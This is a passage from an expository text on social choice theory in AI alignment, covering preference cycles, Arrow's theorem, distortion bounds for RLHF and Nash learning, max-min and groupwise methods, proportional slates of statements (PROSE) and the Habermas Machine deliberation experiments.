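Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier voting-age cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer 16 to 17, 17 to 18, and 18 to 16. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why no set of scores can fit a cycle like this. To predict these majorities, the score for 16 must be ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the score for 17, the score for 17 must be that much higher than the score for 18, and the score for 18 must be that much higher than the score for 16. The three differences would add up to about 2.08, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

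The best fit gives all three ages the same score and predicts a tie in every pairing. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably leave one option slightly ahead. Tuning would then push the model towards that option, although voters' preferences give no reason to favour it.

A more discriminating reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it captures more of people's preferences but also exposes more cycles that it can't fit. A crude model that always gives 17 and 18 the same score hides the cycle, but it can't represent the people who care about the difference. Dong and colleagues tested this tradeoff on synthetic data and three real datasets, and found that the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

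They also cite a proof by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain in large groups of annotators with general preferences. This result may not hold when annotators share a meta-consensus, which can remove a cycle, as it did in the voting-age example.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. No rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy all three of these seemingly reasonable conditions. The rule should rank *a* above *b* whenever everyone does. It should order *a* and *b* using only people's rankings of those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, no single person should dictate the result.

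A reward model ranks answers, so the theorem applies to it. Each rule violates at least one condition for some possible set of preferences. The Borda count, for example, violates independence, so where voters rank green can determine whether red or blue comes out ahead. The theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad or that every group's preferences cause trouble.

There are also ways around the assumptions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Majority rule works well when people all place the options on the same scale and prefer those closer to their favourite. A rule can produce a lottery between options instead of a ranking, or take into account how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings leave out.

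### How much welfare a rule can lose

Ignoring how much people care is what goes wrong in the Pell Grant example. To measure the resulting loss, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted a concept from voting theory called distortion. They assume that each answer *a* has a utility *u*(*a*) between 0 and 1 for each person, meaning how much it is worth to them. For a training method *f*:

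$$\text{distortion}(f) = \text{worst case of} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under } f}$$

The worst case covers every possible population of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter, β:

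$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer that is worth more to them.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

Invented figures for the Pell Grant example show why. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes, and that information about the grant is worth 1 to them and every other topic is worth 0. For the other 80%, the grant is worth 0 and every other topic is worth 0.1. With β = 5, low-income students choose the grant 99% of the time. The other students have only a weak preference against it, so they still choose it 38% of the time. Overall, the grant wins about 50% of its comparisons with any other topic, and the other topics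 also tie with one another. Nothing in the data distinguishes the grant from the rest, yet its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. A method that has to guess among many topics will usually pick one of the others, which provides about 40% of the utility the grant would have.

Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning does not compute scores. It trains a model towards answers that no rival model could beat in more than half of comparisons. In the simplest setting, where the tuned model may depart from the original as far as it likes, RLHF amounts to the Borda count. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, while Nash learning exactly matches the unavoidable minimum of about β/2. Gölz and colleagues could only show that the Borda count's distortion grows no faster than β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian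 Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, tightened this limit to twice the minimum for voters who rank all the options. The table combines these results:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 | Nash learning (the unavoidable minimum) | Best proven limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

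These guarantees rely on people choosing inconsistently. If everyone always chose the answer they valued more, the grant would lose every comparison by 80% to 20%, no matter how much it mattered to poorer students. People who hardly care choose almost at random, so their votes partly cancel out and strong preferences have more influence.

Assuming that people choose inconsistently also changes which voting rules look good, so a distortion bound can be trusted only as far as its assumptions about how people choose. Alipour and Goyal explain that in a standard model without mistakes, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit, while plurality, which elects the option with the most first choices, does as well as any non-random rule can. With Bradley–Terry mistakes, the Borda count's distortion has a modest limit, and plurality's can grow exponentially with β if there are enough options.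 *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) notes that with no assumptions about utilities, no non-random rule limits distortion, and the best random rule for a large electorate is to pick a winner at random, ignoring the votes.

### Is RLHF a decent method on average?

Gölz and colleagues found that when training includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

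Suppose there are three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and β = 10. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. The other 3 people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The original model almost always writes X or Y, and the penalty prevents training from changing that. The choice is therefore effectively between X and Y, and X is far better on average.

But suppose Z appears in the labelled data 20,000 times as often as X or Y. The scores for X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Both nearly always lose, but Y's few devoted supporters help it win 3.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.7 for X. Y gets the higher score, so RLHF moves the model towards Y. The average utility is then 0.0003 instead of 0.1, a more than 300-fold drop.

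*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, traces this failure to the data. It analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores and finds that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × *B*. *B* is a limit on how much an answer's frequency in the labelled data can differ from its frequency in the original model's output, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between them. In the example, the original model writes X about half the time, but X makes up only about 1 in 20,000 labelled answers. The ratio is 10,000, so *B* is at least 9.2. Without any mismatch, annotators would mostly compare X with Y directly, X would win 73% of the time, and training would favour X. In general, RLHF without a mismatch has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a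 constant factor.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF fail. This is a convincing response to the exponential result because developers can draw the candidate answers from the model they are about to tune, but it is less reassuring when they reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues also showed that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Negatively correlated sampling, which Zhang and colleagues used to get a wider range of values into the candidate answers, deliberately breaks this independence. This remedy for missing answers may therefore weaken the guarantee about average welfare, though a theoretical worst case is not evidence that this happened in their training.

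Even a model that perfectly maximizes average utility can leave a small group with nothing. If 95% of users get a utility of 1 from an answer and 5% get 0, the average is 0.95. RLHF can work decently for the population as a whole and still treat some people badly, so most proposed alternatives aim for something other than raising the average.

### Lotteries between answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses probabilities for the options instead of a single winner. Let *M*(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* minus the share who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*:

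$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b) \geq 0$$

In other words, if one answer comes from *p* and another from *q*, on average at least as many people prefer the first as prefer the second. The rule always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so blue gets a probability of 100% in the colour example. In the voting-age cycle, each age gets one third. Nash learning trains a model against rival versions of itself to reach the same goal, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that it approximates a maximal lottery. They also cite a result by Brandl and Brandt that the maximal lottery rule is the only one that satisfies Arrow's main conditions once these are restated for lotteries.

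The drawback is that the rule lets a bare majority determine the answer. In the country that splits 70–30 in favour of keeping the voting age at 18, the maximal lottery selects 18 every time, as it would if the split were 51–49. It randomises when majorities contradict one another rather than whenever people disagree, so it does not provide distributional pluralism. In a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get opposite recommendations by chance. Exact copies of an answer don't disturb the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

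### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. If one set of scores serves several groups, a group's loss compared with a model trained only for that group is at least proportional to:

$$\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta)$$

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and η is its share of the feedback. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum loss is nine times as large for a group supplying 10% of the labels as for one supplying 90%. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, most of the preference data favoured positive reviews and a minority favoured concise ones. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

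Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group. It alternates between the two steps, assigning annotators to the reward model that best explains their choices and then refitting the models. Training then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \text{reward}_g(\pi)$$

where π is the tuned model's behaviour and *g* is a group. Unlike the Borda count, this objective gives a group the same protection whatever its size.

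That protection can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose one answer gives 95% of users a utility of 0.9 and the other 5% a utility of 0.3, while a second answer gives everyone 0.35. The max-min rule picks the second answer, which raises the minority's utility by 0.05 but cuts the average from 0.87 to 0.35.

It also requires comparing groups in a way the data don't allow. Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would leave the predictions unchanged. To identify the worst-off group, a developer has to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale may determine which group gets protection. More data per person would help with a related problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two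 groups with strong, opposing preferences, but under mild conditions two comparisons each are enough to reveal the mix of preferences.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that maximises average welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. The max-min rule is the special case that protects the worst-off person as far as possible. With a looser limit, a developer could reject the second answer in the example above and still rule out answers that are disastrous for a few. The method assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features of an answer, and it requires someone to set the limit.

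### Different answers for different people

A model that has information about its users can give different users different answers. If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single answer satisfies only half of them, but the model can satisfy everyone if it is told which answer each user wants.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that overlap, such as women, pensioners and rural residents. The method keeps one lottery per group, combines the lotteries of a user's groups to produce an answer, and updates them after each comparison. Training a separate model for each group would not work because a 70-year-old rural woman belongs to all three groups and can receive only one answer. Training one for every combination of groups would split the data into ever smaller pieces. With enough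 data, the method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning provides only for the population as a whole.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with separate ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the utility it would have got from the single policy best for it, compared with roughly 78% under Nash learning.

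The error in a group's guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the sample, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as large a total sample as one that makes up 10%. Someone also has to list the groups in advance, and the model needs data on who belongs to each one, both during training and in use. Many users may not want to reveal their religion or political views. Going further and fitting a reward model to each individual may also mean that people hear less that challenges their existing views, a concern Halpern and colleagues mention.

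Personalisation also works only where people can have different things, such as different coffees. A country has a single voting age, so even if each citizen had an assistant that argued perfectly for their position, the country would still need a rule for combining the positions. A mediator that writes one text for a group faces this aggregation problem, much of which a personal adviser can avoid.

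### Labelling to get one's way

The examples so far assume that annotators report their preferences honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they may have a reason not to. In the colour example, red beats blue by 7 points to 6. Suppose two of blue's three supporters still rank blue first but falsely claim to prefer green to red, a comparison they care less about. Red drops to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

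Changing the voting rule does not fully solve the problem of people misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any rule without randomness that can elect any of three or more options is either a dictatorship or gives somebody, in some situation, a reason to misreport.

Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen voter's favourite wins, so nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce this rule's average effects, and that holding a separate vote on each choice between two answers also removes the incentive to lie. But Alipour and Goyal proved that random dictatorship's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options, because each voter's favourite may be useless to everyone else.

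How much this matters depends on who labels the answers. A paid annotator who contributes a few hundred out of a million comparisons has little influence and little reason to use it. The incentives would be stronger if a government invited the public to help train a model that drafts its policies, since a campaign group could tell its members which answers to mark down.

### A rule that someone has to choose

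Applied to the same five people and their honest rankings of red, green and blue, these rules give different results:

| Rule | Result | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in ordinary preference tuning | Red | The three people who prefer blue |
| Copeland rule or maximal lottery | Blue | The two people who rank blue last |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60% of the time, red 40% | Whoever loses the draw |
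| Max-min, if a second choice is worth half a first | Red two thirds of the time, blue one third | The majority, which usually loses |
| A separate model for each group | Red for two people, blue for three | Anyone who needs a joint decision |

Each of these results is correctly calculated, but each rule puts a different value first, such as broad acceptability, majority rule or protection for the worst off. Mathematics can't determine which value should come first, but it can rule out some combinations of promises. A developer who claims that a model reflects everyone's preferences equally should therefore have to say in which sense.

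The limits these theorems place on fair aggregation are not specific to language models. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem belong to a theory that grew up around elections and committees. A national election can also reject a Condorcet winner, reward tactical voting and ignore how strongly people feel, yet few people conclude from this that elections are illegitimate.

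The more serious difference is that an election's rules are public. The law sets in advance who may vote and how officials count the votes, and citizens can campaign to change it. An and Du observe that machine-learning systems often make collective decisions implicitly, without anyone examining the values involved. In preference tuning, the outcome can depend on details that nobody votes on and users rarely hear about, such as who labels the answers, how many paraphrases they see, and whether a script replaces their labels with the majority's choice.

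A public body that uses a model can do better than this by using an established voting rule. The Habermas Machine, for instance, ranks its draft statements with the Schulze method, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. An organiser can also choose several statements that together represent the group, instead of a single winner. For a model that has already been preference-tuned, the developer would need to disclose who the annotators were, how it selected the candidate answers, how it combined conflicting labels, and which groups, if any, it protected from a bad result.

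## Choosing several statements that represent a group in proportion

If a country splits 70–30 on the voting age, a single statement summing up its views must either take the majority's side or avoid the question. But an organiser who only has to report what people think can publish several statements, each representing part of the group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this with a language model. The method turns free-text opinions into a short "slate" of statements, each of which represents an equal share of the participants. Earlier methods of proportional selection choose from a fixed list, such as the comments people submit on the consultation platform Polis, while this one can also produce statements that no participant wrote.

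### Predicting agreement and writing statements

The model must first predict how well a statement captures a person's view, which Fish and colleagues call a discriminative query. In their study of opinions on abortion, GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of a new statement from that person's answers to open questions and ratings of other statements. The scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 counted as 4.6.

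The second job, the generative query, is to write a statement that a subgroup of a certain size would support. GPT-4o was bad at finding people who could agree, but good at writing statements for them once they were found. Fish and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar views and told GPT-4o to write a statement for each cluster that would please the cluster's least satisfied member. They used the predicted ratings to pick the best draft.

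### The algorithm, round by round

Suppose 100 people give their views on the voting age, and the slate has room for five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. In each round, the algorithm looks for the statement with the highest rating from its 20th most satisfied reader, counting only people who have not yet been assigned a statement. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 remaining people who like it most, and leaves them out of later rounds.

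In this invented example, 45 people want to keep the voting age at 18, 30 want to lower it to 16, and 25 want 16 for local elections only:

| Round | Statement | Lowest rating among its 20 people | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep it at 18 | 6 | 80 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18, in other words | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | Lower it to 16 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | Lower it to 16 for local elections | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | Keep it at 18 for now and teach politics in every school | 3 | 0 |

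The last 20 people are left over from all three camps, so their statement is a compromise that none of them likes much. Ten of them prefer the third statement, but it already has its 20 people.

Fish and colleagues proved that, if the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of statements, *u*ᵢ(α) person *i*'s rating of a statement α, and ω(*i*) the statement assigned to that person. Each statement has *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. There must then be no group *S*, statement α and rating θ for which:

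$$|S| \geq \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \geq \theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \;\text{ for every } i \in S$$

No group may have a valid complaint. A group has one if it is big enough to deserve a statement and some possible statement would get at least a certain rating from every member, while every member rates their assigned statement below that level. The ten disappointed supporters of 16 have no valid complaint because they are too few to deserve a statement.

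The proof starts with the first member of a complaining group to receive a statement. The whole group was still waiting at that point, so the algorithm could have chosen the group's preferred statement, which at least 20 people would have rated θ or higher. The statement it chose had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so this member must have rated it θ or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

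Equal shares are also needed to keep the slate proportional. Suppose two thirds of a group hold one view, one third hold another, and the slate has three statements. Without equal shares, a slate with one statement for the majority and two for the minority would pass, since everyone would have a statement they like. A drawback of the common threshold θ is that it treats one person's 5 as higher than another person's 4, so people who rarely give top marks may have to wait for a later round.

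The opinions of thousands of participants may not all fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues proved that the writing step can use random samples of them and still satisfy the condition with high probability, provided that people's opinions have some structure. The necessary sample size doesn't depend on population size, but it grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the number of statements requires a sample about 16 times as large.

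### The abortion pilot

For a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested the whole method in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents, matched to the population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election, and had them describe their views on abortion at length. From these answers the method produced five statements:

- Three say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. They differ mainly in wording.
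- One says that it should be illegal in most cases, because life begins at conception.
- One opposes abortion as a form of birth control, but would allow it after rape or incest or if the mother's life is in danger, and calls for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

The three-to-two split is close to national opinion. In a Pew survey from the same year, 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

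A second sample of 100 people then rated these statements and a baseline slate that GPT-4o had written all at once after receiving everyone's answers. For each slate, Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| How well the assigned statement captured people's views | Algorithm's slate | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
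| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

These ratings are the strongest evidence for the method because they come from people rather than a model. They are inflated, since each person's rating counts only for a statement chosen to suit them. The average over all ten statements was only 2.74. The baseline benefited from the same matching and came close, so most of the success can't be due to the algorithm. Simply asking a model may work less well in other settings. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini was asked to pick representative opinions from a list and did worse than most other methods, but the comparison is unreliable because it sometimes returned too few opinions.

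Fish and colleagues also tested each slate for valid complaints, using the other slate's statements as alternatives. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the baseline. A violation requires 20, so neither slate failed, but the test covered only five alternatives to each slate out of all the statements anyone could write.

The slate is proportional, but it doesn't cover every view. The favorite example statement of about eight people in the first sample would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. No statement on the slate takes that position, though one on the baseline slate comes close. With five statements, a group must include 20% of the participants to be entitled to its own statement. The Overton test would count the missing view as a gap and give no credit for stating the same position three times. An official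 needs that repetition to see how common each position is, but not to learn what the positions are.

### PROSE: a budget of words

A fixed number of statements can be too few for a varied group, and the original method doesn't limit their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) instead limits the total number of words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. Its system, PROSE, first looks for statements that enough people would rate very highly, then lowers the required rating when it finds no more.

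It needs only some text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues tried it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o did both jobs. Nobody asked the reviewers or residents to judge the results, so a separate GPT-4o prompt scored how well each person's assigned statement captured their text, from 1 to 6. These are the average scores:

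| Method | Birth control, even mix of ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

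PROSE came first every time, although two of its four leads on the weight-loss drug could be due to chance. A score of 3 means a statement captures most of a person's points with some omissions or contradictions, so these results are decent for two to four words per person.

The slates are choppy. The one for Bowling Green has 19 entries, including six about traffic and three about internet access. One of the birth-control slates ends with the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that a short statement often draws a few people first, leaving too few supporters for a longer statement that would have represented the whole group.

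The limits they state mostly concern the model. GPT-4o's answers depend on the prompt and may be biased or made up, its drafts get worse when it has to write for many people with diverse opinions, and participants could plant instructions to it in their comments. They intend the method at most to inform decisions. The method is also slow, taking 31 to 65 minutes per slate. Its writing step requires many calls to a model. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids these calls by selecting a few simulated individuals, who represent a larger simulated population in proportion, to respond to each prompt. The result then depends on simulated people, who have so far been poor substitutes for real ones.

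### What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong

The original proof assumes perfect predictions. Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee survives without them. Let β be the largest error in any predicted rating, and δ the number of points by which a draft may fall short of the best possible statement. Let γ be the share of the possible supporters that a draft attracts, and μ the share of the permitted length that the model makes full use of. PROSE's underlying algorithm, in its most thorough version, then rules out only complaints from groups that are

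$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu} \text{ times the normal size, and whose members all fall more than } 2\beta + \delta \text{ points short}$$

Prediction error counts twice because it can make a good statement look worse than it is and a bad one look better. Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. A group that would normally need 20 members now needs 25, and its complaint counts only if every member rates their assigned statement more than 3 points below the rating they would all give the alternative. On a six-point scale, that leaves little of the guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in points.

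In practice, violations occurred but were less severe than this worst case. Boehmer and colleagues sampled 100 alternative statements for each dataset. Judging by the GPT-4o scores, between 5% and 19% of them gave some group a valid complaint against PROSE's slate, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. The full algorithm would allow no valid complaints if the model's answers were perfect.

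### How accurate the predictions are

*The Deliberative Deficit* objects that models seem weak at predicting people's preferences over new statements, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. Its evidence is indirect because it comes from models answering surveys or playing citizens, not from predictions based on a person's own words. Fish and colleagues tested such predictions directly on a highly contested topic. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well when both ratings were of the same statement (83.3%), so it was not just recognising popular statements.

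This is good accuracy, but the participants had given a lot of information, typically spending 26 minutes on their answers. β also can't be derived from the average error of 0.93, because it has to cover the worst prediction. For shorter texts, Boehmer and colleagues checked predictions against real votes by 51 Polis users. For 84% of them, the average predicted score was higher for comments they had voted for than for those they had voted against. This is an easier test, because a model can pass it while getting many individual votes wrong. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs?* (2025) found only moderate accuracy overall, with the best results on religion, politics and science.

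Differences in a model's error between groups threaten fairness more than its average error does. If a model rated everyone's agreement one point too high, Fish and colleagues' algorithm would produce the same slate, because it uses only the order of the ratings. But if the model rated only conservatives' agreement one point too low, statements written for them would get lower ratings than they should. The algorithm would then tend to choose statements for other people first, and more conservatives could be among those left for the last round.

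There is some evidence of such differences. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six older models on choices that 267 Brazilians made between policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. When predicting the choices of participants they had not been trained on, the best four models were right 69–77% of the time. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. The gaps remained when the training data contained equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of conservatives in the sample doesn't fully explain them. However, the models were given only each person's demographic details and political orientation, so adding the person's own writing might narrow the gaps. In the United States, Gong and colleagues found that a model's estimates of group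 opinion were most accurate for moderates and became less accurate towards both ends of the political spectrum.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that such biases still need to be studied and counteracted before anyone uses the method for high-stakes decisions. They also propose a safeguard that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and the organiser adopts the slate only if none of those statements reveals a valid complaint. This protects people whose views the model predicts wrongly, as long as someone has written a statement that expresses those views.

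### From a slate to a decision

A slate gives a public body a text that is short enough to read, keeps opposing positions separate, and shows roughly how much support each has. But producing a slate doesn't make participants deliberate, and those in the abortion pilot filled in a survey without ever hearing one another's reasons.

Officials also shouldn't count the statements as votes. In the voting-age example, 30% of people want to lower the age to 16 in all elections, but only one statement in five supports this, because the other ten supporters were assigned to the compromise. An ordinary poll would measure the percentages more accurately.

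Sometimes the decision is itself a slate, as when a city lets residents divide up part of its budget among several projects. Boehmer and colleagues hope to extend their method to this case, but they considered GPT-4o incapable of the tasks this would require, which are inventing projects that residents like and estimating their costs.

Some decisions, such as setting a voting age, need a single answer. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a proportional veto for cases where a group needs one text. Roughly, 20% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer at least 80% of the possible alternatives to it. This protects minorities from a text they would find among the worst on offer. The surviving statement may still leave out the voting age, and a parliament or a referendum would then have to set it.

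## The Habermas Machine experiments

A slate of statements can present opposing positions separately, but some groups have to endorse a single text, which an AI mediator can draft for them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the best-known test of such a system, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, in *Science* in October 2024. The paper reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, named its system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

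### The 2022 predecessor

Several of the same researchers had published a simpler version two years earlier, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They asked groups of four or five people to write down their opinions on questions about British politics. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted 16 statements for each group. Their reward model predicted a separate score for each member, based on what that member had written, whereas an ordinary reward model gives an answer one score for everyone.

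To combine the members' scores, they used a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement and *n* is the size of the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α is 0, the result is the average score. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score in the group, which is the score the max-min rule uses. Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest one.

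Groups preferred the resulting statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been prompted in more than 70% of comparisons. The statements also depended on what the members had written. When the researchers left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling them, those members agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. The excluded and included members rated the statement's quality about equally.

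Bakker and colleagues give an example, picked at random from the divisive questions, about whether to lower speed limits. One person was mostly content with the current limits, another wanted lower limits only in places such as built-up areas, and a third wanted lower limits in general to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement included some of the third person's reasons but not the demand for lower limits. It called the current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

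### From opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine adds a round of criticism and replaces the scores with rankings. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion with reasons, in 65 words on average.
2. A further-trained version of Chinchilla drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
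4. A simulated election among the drafts, using these predicted rankings, produces a winner. The system repeats the process to obtain several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and a real election selects one.
6. Each person privately criticises the selected statement. The system then drafts and elects revised statements, taking the critiques into account, and the participants rank those too.
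7. Finally, participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

Researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and the reward model on those participants' rankings. A simulated election based on the reward model's predictions selects the drafts that people see, and they then vote to choose the winner. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences incorrectly, that person can still vote against a bad draft but can't vote for a good one that lost the simulated election.

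Tessler and colleagues (2026) write that they gave up scores because adding them up assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike something.

### The Schulze method

Both elections use a voting rule that Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, which compares the options two at a time. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) reports that more than 200 organisations use the rule, including the software project Debian.

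Suppose the machine has three drafts on the voting age. Draft X would lower it to 16, draft Y would lower it for local elections only, and draft Z would keep it at 18. Two people rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Z, Y, X, and one ranks them Y, X, Z.

| Pairing | Votes |
|---|---|
| Y against X | 3–2 |
| Y against Z | 3–2 |
| X against Z | 3–2 |

Y is the Condorcet winner, so the Schulze method elects it. Only one person ranks Y first, so a rule that counted only first choices would have placed it last. The Schulze method suits a mediator because it can find a compromise that is almost everybody's second choice.

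If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest victory. Suppose that in a group of nine, X beats Y by 6–3, Y beats Z by 7–2, and Z beats X by 5–4. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 6, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of 5. X's direct victory over Y also has a strength of 6, while the chain from Y to X through Z has a strength of 5. X therefore wins, and the method overrides the narrowest majority, Z's 5–4 victory over X.

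Schulze also proves that the method satisfies independence of clones, which means that if every voter ranks a statement and its near-copies next to one another, adding more copies neither helps nor hurts the position they express. This matters because a language model asked for 16 drafts may write the same thing several times. In the earlier example with three colours, adding green switched the Borda count's winner from blue to red, but the Schulze method picks blue with or without green.

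### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group served as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members then ranked one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The abstract of the *Science* article gives the study's total of 5,734 as the number of participants for this result, but only 439 people took part in the comparison.

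The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected both rankings and ratings. After correcting for length, Tessler and colleagues still found that people gave the machine's statements higher endorsement ratings. In the article, they don't report a corrected result for the rankings behind the 56%.

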